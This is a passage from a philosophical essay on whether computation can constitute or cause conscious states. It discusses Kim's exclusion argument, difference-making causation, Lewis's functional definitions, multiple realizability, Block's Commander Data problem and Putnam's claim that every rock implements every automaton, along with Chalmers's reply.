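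The nine steps also apply only to a causal role for computation. Jones said so a few days later, in an exchange that Meeker (2009) reproduces in another message titled *Re: Dreaming On*. Jones explained that computational functionalism identifies mental states with functional states, as we identify fire with combustion. It does not claim that one causes the other, as fire causes smoke.

Nyman objected that he could find no common physical result when different machines run the same program, only a common formal description. A car driving from A to B, by contrast, makes physically the same journey on petrol or diesel, so the fuel makes no difference. He said that supposing the machines all have the same experience takes a further assumption. Meeker answered that "doing the same computation" is not purely formal, because to say why one process is a computation and another is not, we have to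 mention its effects on its surroundings.

Meeker's answer is sound but incomplete. A brain's computations make muscles contract, and two systems with different parts could produce the same wince, but this doesn't show that they would feel the same pain. Jones granted that nobody without a prior view would expect physical differences to leave experience unchanged. He said the theory makes a substantive claim when it holds that such differences leave experience unchanged whenever they don't affect the computation. That claim could be true, but, as Nyman complained, repeating that the differences are irrelevant to the computation doesn't defend it.

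### Kim's exclusion argument

Among academic philosophers, Jaegwon Kim made the best-known case that higher-level causes have nothing left to do. He developed it over several decades, and gives full versions in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Suppose that Anna scrapes her knee, feels pain and winces. Kim argues that the following claims cannot all be true:

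- *Efficacy.* Anna's pain causes her to wince.
- *Closure.* The wince is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, some event N in her nervous system.
- *Distinctness.* Her pain is not the same thing as N.
- *Exclusion.* If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and occurring at the same time also causes it, unless the event is overdetermined.
- *No overdetermination.* The wince is not overdetermined, as a death is when two assassins shoot the victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been enough.

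Someone who gives up efficacy becomes an epiphenomenalist and has to say that nobody ever winces because of pain or takes an aspirin because of a headache. Giving up closure means giving up the empirical principle that supports physicalism in the first place. Most functionalists accept distinctness because they think pain is multiply realizable, so a Martian could be in pain without N. Exclusion rests on the thought that since N was enough to make Anna wince, there was nothing left for her pain to cause. It also seems incredible that everything anyone does should have two causes, like a death from two bullets when either would have been enough.

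Kim argues that the same problem arises when a pain causes another mental state instead of a muscle movement. Suppose Anna's pain makes her worry. The worry, he says, supervenes on some neural state, and once that neural state occurs Anna will worry, whatever happened before. Her pain can therefore cause the worry only by causing the neural state, which is physical and has a sufficient physical cause.

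The argument also applies to programs. The voltages in the laptop's circuit were sufficient for it to swap 4 and 1. The laptop also seems to have swapped them because it had compared them and found 4 larger. But this comparison is apparently distinct from the voltages, since the cogwheel machine makes the same comparison without them. By exclusion, the comparison did nothing to cause the swap.

Kim himself responded by denying that a mental state is distinct from its physical realizers wherever he could reduce it to them. For Kim, a successful reduction preserves a higher-level cause, because something identical with a physical cause does whatever that cause does. Nyman instead thinks that reduction takes away the higher-level cause's causal work.

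### Hearts, neurons and storms

The exclusion argument seems to rule out too many causes. A heart pumps blood, but the heart's particles are sufficient for every movement of the blood. If that means computations cause nothing, then hearts and neurons apparently cause nothing either. Nyman's list of things that reduce to physics also includes weather and oceans, yet most people believe that storms sink ships. A physicalist who accepted that neurons cause nothing could not say that brain processes cause behaviour, and so could not use the argument to favour brains over programs.

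Kim answered by distinguishing the relation between wholes and parts from the relation between roles and realizers. A table may have a mass of ten kilograms, which none of its parts has, so it can bend a shelf that no part of it could bend. In the same way, a neuron can do things that no single molecule in it can. These are physical properties of larger things, and causal closure allows for them. By contrast, the role of pain and the neural state that fills it both belong to Anna at the same time, and Kim thought that two candidates compete to be the cause only in cases like this. Ned Block objected in 2003 that if physics has no bottom level, causal powers would still drain away through ever smaller things. Kim replied that a neuron's firing is identical with a complicated event among its molecules, so the powers have nowhere to drain to.

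This preserves the causal powers of neurons more easily than those of hearts. Something is a heart because it pumps blood, and an artificial heart made of plastic and metal can fill the same role. Kim can say that Anna's heart keeps her alive, because its beating is identical with the contraction of a particular muscle, but he can't say that hearts in general have causal powers of their own. He can treat computation the same way. The laptop's sorting has the causal powers of certain voltages, and the other machine's sorting has those of certain wheels. If computation does no causal work only in the sense that hearts do none, that is hardly a reason to leave it out of an explanation.

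Nyman could instead accept that storms are ways of speaking about particles, because once we know what all the particles do, nothing about the storm is left to explain. He would say that we cannot treat experience the same way, since each of us knows at first hand that it is there. This distinction is reasonable, but it changes the argument's subject to whether experience reduces to anything physical. It does not seem to, and that is just as much a difficulty for someone who thinks that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Nyman would agree, given his doubts about physics as an account of the mind, but then he has not found a special problem with computation.

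### One event under two descriptions

Another reply denies that the computation is distinct from the physical activity. In the September thread, Jones, posting as 1Z, said that on the standard view each token of a computation is identical with a token of physical activity, and so has the causal powers of its physical realizer. The laptop's comparison of 4 and 1 was an event in its circuits. That event caused the swap, so the comparison caused the swap.

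This reply works against Nyman's second premise as he states it. If "the laptop is sorting" is shorthand for certain voltages, then the sorting is those voltages and has all of their effects. In the same way, "salt" is a short word for sodium chloride, and salt has all the effects that sodium chloride has.

Kim would say that token identity is not enough, because only some of an event's properties matter to a given effect. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The same event has a pitch and may also have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch. Similarly, the event in the laptop may have caused the swap because of its voltages, and its being a comparison may have made no difference. When Nyman heard Jones's reply, he asked whether there could be a material world with exactly the same computations and no consciousness. This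 amounts to asking whether a physical event's computational properties have anything to do with its being conscious.

The comparison with the soprano doesn't quite fit sorting. The glass would still have broken if the note had meant something else, or nothing. But if we held the laptop's voltages and wiring fixed, the circuit would have to swap items that were out of order, because in this laptop being out of order is the relation between voltages that triggers a swap. Chalmers offers a general view of this kind. *Re: Chalmers on Computation*, an online discussion of his work, quotes him as saying that "a computation provides an abstract specification of the causal organization of a system". If he is right, describing the laptop as sorting already describes which of its states cause which others, with most of the physical detail left out.

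Kim can accept this for the laptop and still insist that the cause is the particular pattern of voltages, because the other two systems achieve their swaps without it. What the three systems share would then be a useful description, not a further cause. To answer him, the functionalist has to show that the less detailed description can be the better account of the cause.

### Causes that make a difference

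Stephen Yablo argued in *Mental Causation* (1992) that a cause should be proportional to its effect. It should include enough to bring the effect about and no detail that makes no difference. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo concludes that the cause was the triangle's being red. He thought that pain is related to its neural realizers much as red is to scarlet, so pain can be the proportional cause of a wince.

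Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this idea into a test in 2009. A makes a difference to B if two conditionals are true:

- if A had been the case, B would have been the case;
- if A had not been the case, B would not have been the case.

We can apply the test to the laptop, which started from 4, 1, 3, 2 and stopped after the third pass. Suppose A is the exact set of voltages at the start. The first conditional is true, but the second is false, because the laptop would still have stopped after the third pass if one voltage had been slightly higher but within the range that represents the same number.

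The laptop stopped after three passes because some number in the row had two larger numbers ahead of it and none had more. The exact row, 4, 1, 3, 2, is still too specific to be the relevant cause, because 3, 1, 4, 2 also takes three passes. In a bubble sort, each pass moves one larger number from in front of a smaller number to behind it. If we count the larger numbers ahead of each number in 4, 1, 3, 2, the largest count is two, for the number 2, which has 4 and 3 ahead of it. Two passes therefore put the row in order, and the laptop stops after a third in which it finds nothing to swap. If the largest count had been one, it would have stopped after the second pass, and if it had been three, after the fourth. The largest count was also two for the cogwheels and the cards, so this is the reason common to all three systems.

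James Woodward reaches a similar result from a theory of causation on which, roughly, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X in the right way. In a 2008 paper, he discusses recordings from the brains of monkeys that intend to reach for a target. Many slightly different patterns of firing can realize the same intention. Replacing one of these patterns with another would not change where the monkey reaches, but replacing the intention would. Woodward concludes that the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern of firing.

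On these accounts, the exclusion principle as Kim states it is false, because a physical cause can be sufficient for an effect without being what made the difference. List and Menzies show that a higher-level cause can also exclude a physical one. If the higher-level state would have had the same effect when realized by any nearby physical state, then the higher-level state, rather than the exact physical state, makes the difference.

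Kim replied that all this concerns dependence, and that causing something means producing it. On his view, the pigeon pecked because light of a particular wavelength struck its eye and set off particular neurons, and the redness contributed nothing further. Nyman seems to think of causes in the same way, since he asks whether computation could change the transfers of energy in a circuit. Barry Loewer has objected that fundamental physics does not contain production in this sense. Its laws relate the whole state of a region at one time to its state later, and do not pick out some events as producing others. We also commonly count absences as causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it, but absences transfer no energy. These are good reasons to doubt that production is the only kind of causation, though a defender of Kim may still think it is the kind that matters here.

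Michael Baumgartner raised a more technical objection to Woodward in 2009. Under Woodward's original rules, an experimenter testing whether X causes Y has to change X without changing Y by some other route. But nobody can change a monkey's intention without also changing its neurons, and the neurons affect the reach, so no experiment could show that the intention is a cause. Woodward has since amended the rules to let an intervention change whatever X supervenes on. The amendment makes sense, because a change in the neurons that realize an intention is not an independent disturbance of the experiment. But it assumes that a state and its realizer are not rival causes, an assumption Kim rejected.

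If causes are difference-makers, computation has a good claim to be a cause of sorting, and probably of behaviour such as wincing or saying "that hurts". To say the same of pain itself, we would need to know that changing Anna's neurons while preserving their computation would leave her pain as it was, and that changing the computation would change the pain. We can check when a laptop stops or where a monkey reaches, but we couldn't check Anna's pain by asking her, because with the computation preserved she would go on saying that it hurt whether or not it did.

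## Whether consciousness is a functional role or the brain state that fills it

Suppose that when Anna scrapes her knee, her C-fibres fire, and this firing fills the role of pain. Reductive physicalists agree that her pain is something physical, but some say it is the firing itself, while others say it is her having some state or other that fills the role. If the second view is right and the role is computational, Anna's pain consists in a computation, whereas on the first view computation at most helps us to find the pain.

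### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to explain how causal roles can define mental words. A detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X fired three shots into the study, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y and Z, but they can follow the story because they know all the other words. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did exactly these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

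Lewis treats words for mental states like the detective's names. He asks us to collect the platitudes about pain, meaning the things everyone knows about what causes it and what it causes, and to treat them as one long story. Most of the real platitudes would say only that one thing tends to cause another, but three simple clauses are enough to show the method:

1. Injury causes pain.
2. Pain causes worry.
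3. Pain and worry together cause wincing.

We now replace "pain" with *x* and "worry" with *y*, and say that some pair of states fits the story:

∃*x* ∃*y* (injury causes *x*, and *x* causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause wincing).

Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental words. We can then define pain and worry as the first and second members of the only pair of states that fits the sentence. Clause 2 connects pain with worry, but the definition isn't circular, because it defines both at once in terms of injury, wincing and causation.

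The rest is up to neuroscientists. Suppose they find that injury causes C-fibre firing, that this firing causes activity in some brain area D, that the two together cause wincing, and that no other pair of states does all this. Then we can argue as follows:

- Pain is the state that fills the pain role (by definition).
- C-fibre firing is the state that fills the pain role (by neuroscience).
- So pain is C-fibre firing.

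Smart accepted that sensations are brain processes because that view was simpler than dualism. Here the identity follows from the two premises, without an appeal to simplicity.

Lewis would accept states that fit most of the platitudes, so there could still be pain if clause 3 of the toy theory turned out to be false. But if nothing came close to fitting, "pain" would name nothing, just as "X" would name nobody if the detective had made everything up. "Worry" would name nothing either, because we defined the two words together. Eliminativists about pain would then be right. If something does fit, however, being able to replace the word "pain" with its definition doesn't show that pain is unreal. Lewis says that whatever exists according to a true theory really exists, which is close to Alston's view of paraphrase.

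The premise about meaning is more doubtful. Lewis admits that the story in which "pain" was introduced as a term in a theory is a myth. His working hypothesis is that the word means what it would have meant if the myth were true. As evidence, he mentions that many philosophers have found it plausible to define mental states through behaviour. This suggests that the platitudes are part of what we mean by "pain", but it doesn't show that they are all of it.

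### The state or the role

Lewis thinks that "pain" names the state that fills the role. David Armstrong reached the same view independently in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), which defines a mental state as one "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". On this realizer reading, the role picks out pain as "the tallest person in the room" might pick out Anna. Anna only happens to fit that description, and if someone taller had walked in, it would have picked out that person instead. Similarly, Lewis holds that some other state might have filled the role and so been pain.

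Saul Kripke denied this, because he thought that "pain" names the same thing in every possible situation. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) asks us in reply to recall a severe pain and imagine that a different state had filled the role then, with everything else as similar as possible. He does not think we could tell the difference. But if "pain" always names the state that actually filled the role, we would not have been in pain in the imagined case, and anyone can tell being in pain from not being in pain. Lewis concedes that an opponent who thinks pain is non-physical could resist this argument.

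On the role reading, by contrast, pain is the property of being in some state that fills the role. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), Block explains this kind of property with sleeping pills. A pill is dormitive if it has some property that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property, so it realizes dormitivity, but other properties can realize it too. In the same way, C-fibre firing would realize pain in Anna without being pain.

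Lewis agrees that everyone in pain shares the property of being in a state that fills the role. But he denies that this property is pain, because pain has effects and he thinks the shared property has none. If someone fries meat in Footscray, he says, it cooks because someone fried it, not because it has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. He concludes that defenders of the role reading have the right properties in mind but give them the wrong names.

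The disagreement affects what computation can contribute, even though this makes it sound merely verbal. Suppose the role of pain is computational, so that filling it means carrying out part of some program. On the realizer reading, computation has no constitutive role, because Anna's pain consists in C-fibre firing. It has no causal role either, because the firing is what makes her wince. Computation keeps a classificatory role, since we use the program to decide which of her states to call pain. It also keeps an explanatory role. As Lewis points out, saying that Anna winced because she was in pain implies that something in her fills the pain role, and therefore that there are regular causal connections between injury, that state and wincing.

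If consciousness is the functional role, computation also constitutes it, because being in pain is having the relevant part of the program running. It is less certain that the functional state causes anything. If Kim's exclusion argument works, C-fibre firing leaves it nothing to cause, just as a barbiturate seems to leave nothing for its dormitivity, or power to induce sleep, to cause. But if causes are difference-makers, the functional state may be a better candidate for the cause than C-fibre firing.

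None of this follows from Lewis's definitions alone, because the platitudes do not describe a program. They cover injuries, winces and a handful of mental states, whereas a program for a brain might have billions of states. Block calls the view that the roles come from a scientific theory of the mind rather than common sense "psychofunctionalism". Someone who thinks the mind is a program is more naturally a psychofunctionalist than a follower of Lewis.

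### The madman and the Martian

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis tests theories of pain on two imaginary people. The madman is a human whose pain has different causes and effects from ours. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to prevent it. The Martian's pain has the same causes and effects as ours, but he has no neurons. When someone pinches him, fluid inflates small cavities in his feet.

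Lewis thought both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. A type physicalist who identifies pain with C-fibre firing has to say the Martian feels none. Someone who identifies pain with the functional role can say the Martian is in pain, but not the madman, because nothing in him fills that role.

Lewis solves this by relativising pain to a population. Someone is in pain if they are in the state that usually fills the pain role in the appropriate population. For human beings that state is C-fibre firing, so the madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire. For Martians it is the inflation of the cavities. Lewis gives four considerations for choosing the population. It should preferably be ours, since the concept of pain is ours. The person should belong to it, and should preferably not be exceptional within it. It should be a natural kind, such as a species. The Martian's species meets all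 of these except being ours, and humanity meets all of them for the madman except that he is exceptional within it.

Eric Schwitzgebel objects, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), that whether someone is in pain should depend only on what is going on inside them. He imagines a man in a state that fills the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and perhaps a few others. According to Lewis, the man is in pain. But if someone killed everyone except him and those few, he would no longer be an exception, and on Lewis's view the same state would now be hunger instead of pain, even though the deaths had no effect on his body.

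In his postscript to *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis himself asks why someone's pain should depend on "what causes what in the case of someone else". He also thought a mental state need not always play its usual role, since a state that normally does one thing may do another in a defective calculator. He could not fully respect both intuitions and called his view a compromise.

The compromise is a problem for computational functionalism. The man in Schwitzgebel's example has the internal organisation of someone who is hungry, but on Lewis's account he feels pain. So running the hunger part of the program isn't enough to make him hungry. Whether he is hungry depends on which states run that part in the rest of his species.

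A computational functionalist can avoid this by denying that the madman is in pain. We are inclined to say he is in pain partly because Lewis describes him that way, so the denial is more plausible than it first seems. The nearest real cases are people with pain asymbolia, who after certain brain injuries say they feel pain but do not mind it. Their pain has lost some of its usual effects, but bodily injury still causes it and they still report it, so a functionalist can say it fills most of the role.

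### Octopuses, jade and corkscrews

The Martian is a fictional example of multiple realizability. In 1967 Putnam used real animals to argue against type physicalism, the theory that mental states are brain states. He said the theory fails if even one psychological word, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus but corresponds to a different physical state in each.

By 1969, Lewis had answered this by saying that pain can be one physical state in humans and another in Martians, just as the winning number can differ from one lottery to the next. In 1992, Kim developed a similar reply by comparing pain with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists had tested only jadeite, they would have learned nothing about nephrite. Kim argued that if very different states realize pain in humans, octopuses and Martians, then pain is likewise not a single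 scientific kind. It splits into human pain, octopus pain and Martian pain, and each can have its own local reduction to the physical states of that species.

If Kim is right, multiple realizability is compatible with reduction and makes the shared role scientifically uninteresting. But sorting differs from jade. We can work out how many passes a bubble sort needs from the starting order of the items, and the rule holds for laptops, cogwheels and people with cards, because anything that broke it would not be running a bubble sort. So generalisations that follow from the role carry over from one realizer to another. For pain, these would include its effects on behaviour and other mental states. They would include how pain feels only if the feeling also depends on the role alone, which is disputed.

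Some apparent cases of multiple realization also disappear when we describe the realizer better. Lewis imagines two calculators that differ only in the position of a switch, which selects the register where each machine stores the digit it carries. We could say that register A fills that storage role in one machine and register B in the other, or equally that the same thing fills it in both, namely the state of whichever register the switch has selected. Lewis suspects that some variation between human brains is like this.

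Other philosophers doubt that multiple realization is common in real brains. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that neuroscientists routinely match up brain areas across species and learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which they would have little reason to expect to work if each species realized vision in its own way. Bechtel and Mundale also argue that philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. We call both an octopus and a person "hungry" because they look for food, ignoring many differences in how they do it, but we count their brains as different because of details. If we described minds and brains at the same level of detail, much of this mismatch would go away.

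Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), which counts two things as different realizations only if they do the same job by different mechanisms. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two winged levers pass, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove a cork. Polger and Shapiro apply this test to experiments in which Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see with it, which looks like a new realization of vision. Polger and Shapiro reply that this part of the brain developed some of the structure of normal visual cortex, and that the ferrets saw less well with it.

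These doubts weaken Putnam's argument from real animals. If every creature that feels pain has broadly the same kind of brain state, a physicalist need not define pain by its role. The doubts do less to weaken the claim that a Martian could feel pain, which was never based on neuroscience. Matching the level of detail also creates a problem for type physicalists. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, and the more coarsely we describe a brain state in order to find it in both people and octopuses, the more our description resembles a description of a role.

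### Nyman's demand for a single reduction

The September 2009 exchange between Nyman and Jones also centred on multiple realizability. Nyman complained that computational functionalists tie one kind of experience to "a teeming plurality of heterogeneous physical states". He thought that a physical theory of mind should connect each experience with specific physical events. John Searle's approach at least aims to do this, since he holds that particular biological processes in the brain produce consciousness. Computational functionalists cannot rule out any material in advance, so Nyman thought they could never find a single physical reduction of an experience. In August he had concluded that one could not believe in both the computational theory and physicalism.

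Jones answered that brains and computers are both material. He told Nyman that the theory was never meant to be the kind of reduction Nyman wanted, and that it counts as materialist "because it doesn't require anything immaterial". He also saw an advantage in allowing different realizers, because it lets us say that two people are both apprehensive even if their brains differ in fine detail. This doesn't imply that anything could be conscious, since computers may be a small subset of physical systems, and conscious computers a small subset of those.

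Nyman accepted the example of the two apprehensive people, but he wanted a physical explanation of why the fine differences between their brains do not matter, beyond Jones's claim that they make no computational difference.

Jones is right that physicalists don't need a single physical reduction for each kind of thing. No single physical description fits all clocks, and nobody takes this as evidence that clocks are immaterial. If we still want a reduction, Kim's local reductions would give us one account of apprehension in people and another in Martians. So Nyman has not shown that the two views are incompatible.

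His request for an explanation is harder to meet. It doesn't matter whether a clock contains springs or sand, because clocks are for telling the time. We have no comparable account of why only computational differences should matter to pain. Jones granted that the computational theory offers "nothing specific" to solve the hard problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience. He also told Nyman that physicalists would be in trouble if one physical system could carry out more than one computation, though he did not think the theory implied this.

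### Block's harder problem

Block agrees that we cannot yet explain why a given brain state feels the way it does, but he thinks physicalists face a further problem. He starts from two views that many physicalists hold. Phenomenal realism is the view that consciousness is real and that we cannot define it in functional terms just by thinking about the concept. Naturalism, as Block uses the term, is the view that we should assume by default that conscious states, and the similarities between them, have a scientific nature.

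He then asks whether Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, is conscious. He stipulates that Data is a "merely superficial" functional duplicate of us, meaning that Data's states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, but the hardware that fills these roles has nothing physically important in common with a brain.

Anna can reasonably believe that her friends feel pain, because they resemble her both in their functional organisation and in their brains. The android Data resembles her only in organisation. Studying more people would not settle whether Data feels pain, because in people the role of pain and the brain state that fills it always occur together, so we could not tell which of the two the feeling depends on. Asking Data would not help either, and neither would asking Anna after her neurons had been replaced with chips one by one, because their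 answers would be the same with or without the feeling.

Naturalism seems to support the answer that Data is not conscious. If he had experiences like ours, some scientific similarity between him and us would have to explain it. One candidate is the shared role, but a phenomenal realist has no reason to think that experience could consist in such a superficial resemblance. Another is the property of having either a brain state like Anna's or a silicon state like Data's, but that is hardly a similarity. The remaining candidate is something non-physical. Yet Block thinks that none of this is real evidence that Data feels nothing, and that we cannot conceive of what such evidence would be. People who accept both naturalism and phenomenal realism therefore have a default answer that they have no good grounds to believe.

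Data might feel nothing, and Block describes this possibility with the idea of an ersatz mental state, which has the role of pain but lacks the feeling. If such states are possible, different hardware can realize the role of pain even if there is only one way to have pain. In an essay that Nyman quotes, Jones considers what would follow in practice if consciousness required the right hardware as well as the right software. If we copied a program that could converse like a person onto one kind of machine after another, they would all give the same answers, but we would eventually reach a machine that wasn't conscious, and we couldn't find that out by talking to it.

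Lewis would say that Data is in pain for the same reason the Martian is. He rejects the idea that a state could have everything it takes to be pain and still not feel like pain. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he answers the complaint that his theory leaves out information about how experiences feel. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know what it is like, and physiology lessons will not teach them. Lewis says that tasting it gives them abilities, such as recognising and imagining the taste, but no new information. He is an eliminativist about this supposed information, although he is a reductive physicalist about pain.

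Block admits that someone who shares Lewis's outlook can take the problem as a reason to reject phenomenal realism. But the problem remains for everyone else. Block is addressing the many physicalists who reject Lewis's definitions because they think we recognise pain directly by how it feels.

### Papineau's answer

Papineau argued in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) that there is no fact about whether Data is conscious, which would give Block's problem a different solution. In every human being, the role of pain and the state that fills it occur together, so people have used the word "pain" successfully without deciding which of the two it refers to. Their use of the word therefore doesn't settle whether it applies to Data, who has the role without the human brain state. On this view, if we knew everything about his hardware and functional organisation, we would not be missing anything.

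Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, explain how such gaps in meaning arise. Scientists do not need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, because all atoms have nuclei. The question would matter only if some turned out not to have them. When physicists discovered in the nineteenth century that heat was not a fluid, they concluded that caloric, the fluid they had believed in, did not exist. But when astronomers discovered that stars were not fixed in celestial spheres, they went on believing in stars. Brown and Papineau think that the earlier meanings of "caloric" and "star" left both options open, and that scientists could have chosen differently. They argue from this that physicalists and illusionists differ only over how to make the word "conscious" precise.

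If Papineau is right, scientists could not discover whether pain consists in a computation or in a type of brain state. Either would be an acceptable way to make the word "pain" more precise. Computation would be constitutive of pain only if we decided to use the word for the functional role.

Papineau thinks physicalists should distrust the intuition, which most people will have, that there must be a fact about whether Data feels pain. He says the intuition makes sense for a dualist, who thinks of pain as something extra that Data may or may not have, but physicalists deny that there is anything extra. Lewis similarly suggested that when it is vague whether a mental word applies, the indecision may lie in our language rather than in what we describe.

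A physicalist can hold this position consistently, but it is hard to accept in one's own case. Suppose a surgeon were about to replace Anna's brain with Data's hardware and then scrape her knee. She would want to know whether the scrape would hurt. Physicists lost nothing by giving up the word "caloric", but Anna seems to be asking about more than a word. A dualist could take that as evidence against physicalism. Although Anna can't help asking her question, Papineau has to say that it has no answer.

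## Whether physical facts settle what a system computes

A reductive physicalist can say that Anna's pain consists in a computation only if some physical fact makes it true that her brain performs it. Otherwise her pain would depend partly on something non-physical, or on how someone chose to describe her. The topic-neutral description of a bubble sort mentions a row of items and swaps between neighbours. It leaves open which physical states count as items, and when two slightly different states count as the same item. Unless physical facts settle these questions, they don't determine whether the laptop is sorting.

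### The simple mapping account

Putnam gave the most permissive definition of implementation in the 1960s. Philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains it, a physical system performs a computation if:

- there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation; and
- whenever the computation goes from state *S*₁ to state *S*₂, and the system is in a physical state that maps onto *S*₁, the system then goes into a physical state that maps onto *S*₂.

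A physical system usually has far more states than a computation does, which means many physical states have to map onto one computational state. In the laptop, every voltage pattern within a certain range maps onto the number 4. But the definition puts no limit on which physical states we may group together. The second condition also concerns only what actually happens, so a system that never enters a state that maps onto *S*₁ cannot violate the condition for *S*₁.

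### Putnam's theorem

Putnam later used this permissiveness against the functionalism he had helped to found. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) examines the proof in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

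Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the total states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. These sets do not overlap, because no state recurs. We want the rock to implement a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and so goes through the sequence ABABABA. We define:

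A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

The rock is then in A for the first minute, in B for the second, and so on, as the machine's table requires. If we had grouped the first four sets as A and the last three as B, the rock would have gone through the sequence AAAABBB in the same seven minutes.

A rock can also sort a list in this way. Sorting 4, 1, 3, 2 by bubble sort takes nine comparisons, so the run has ten stages, counting the start. We watch the rock for ten minutes and map each minute onto one stage. By the same method, the rock could perform whatever computation Anna's brain performs when she is in pain. If performing that computation is enough for pain, the rock is in pain too. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the basis of a theory of the mind. John Searle, who similarly claimed that his wall was running a word processor, concluded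 that computation exists only relative to an observer.

Putnam admitted that it is harder to show that a rock implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, because a rock does not produce the required outputs. But he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. Anything that turned 4, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4 would then be performing both a bubble sort and a merge sort. Functionalism would also collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just having dispositions to behave in certain ways.

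### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go from A to B. For a system to implement a machine, it must be such that if it were in A, however it had got there, it would go into B. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state outside all seven sets. One could also object that "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" is not a natural physical state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

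A machine's table also covers transitions that don't occur on a given run. The laptop that sorted 4, 1, 3, 2 would have sorted 2, 4, 1, 3 if someone had entered that instead. Nothing in our mapping of the rock corresponds to this, so Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the machine. Tim Maudlin has questioned whether transitions that never occur could matter to experience, but Chalmers holds that they are part of what it is to perform a computation.

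Chalmers then shows that this requirement is too weak on its own. Suppose a rock contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. The dial's unused settings provide physical states for the parts of the automaton's table that this run never reaches. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. To implement automata with inputs, a system also needs a memory that enters a different state for each possible sequence of inputs. If we add a dial and such a memory to a device that answers "zero" to every number, the device implements a machine that works out whether the number is prime and then answers "zero" either way.

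To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the system's states to have separate components. He describes computations as combinatorial-state automata, in which an overall state is a list of smaller states, and the table specifies how each of these depends on the others. Each item on the list must correspond to a different region of the physical system. The laptop stores its four numbers in four different places. If we changed only the third number, the laptop would make whatever swaps the new row required. Even if each place could hold only the numbers 1 to 4, the laptop would have to handle all 256 possible rows correctly.

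This condition is very hard to meet for large computations. An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the table constrains what follows each one. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these constraints at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Chalmers's requirements exclude Putnam's rock, Searle's wall, clocks with dials, and a wind-up toy that can only repeat one run. They also exclude the device that always answers "zero", unless it has the inner structure of a prime tester. A system in which every component records the previous states of all the others still qualifies. With three components, such a system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers thinks it should not count, and admits that his definition needs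 a further condition to exclude it. Nobody could build such a system, so it hardly affects the dispute about brains.

But the demand for separate regions may exclude too much. Many computers move a number from one part of memory to another while running a program, so no fixed region corresponds to it. Chalmers leaves open how to relax the demand. He cannot drop it, because then a "component" could be any collection of states of the whole system, and Putnam could use his method again.

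Anderson and Piccinini proposed a different restriction in 2024. They require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it is mapped to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock warming in the sun, whose successive temperatures we map onto 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails the requirement because we can work out from its temperature how far along the sequence it is, but we can't work this out from knowing only that it is in state 0. This restriction gives a reason to reject Putnam's groupings without relying on an idea of naturalness.

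These replies give the reductive physicalist a good answer to Putnam. Whether a system implements a given automaton depends on its parts, their states and the laws that connect them, all of which are physical. But as Chalmers says, a system can implement more than one automaton at once.

### One gate that computes both AND and OR

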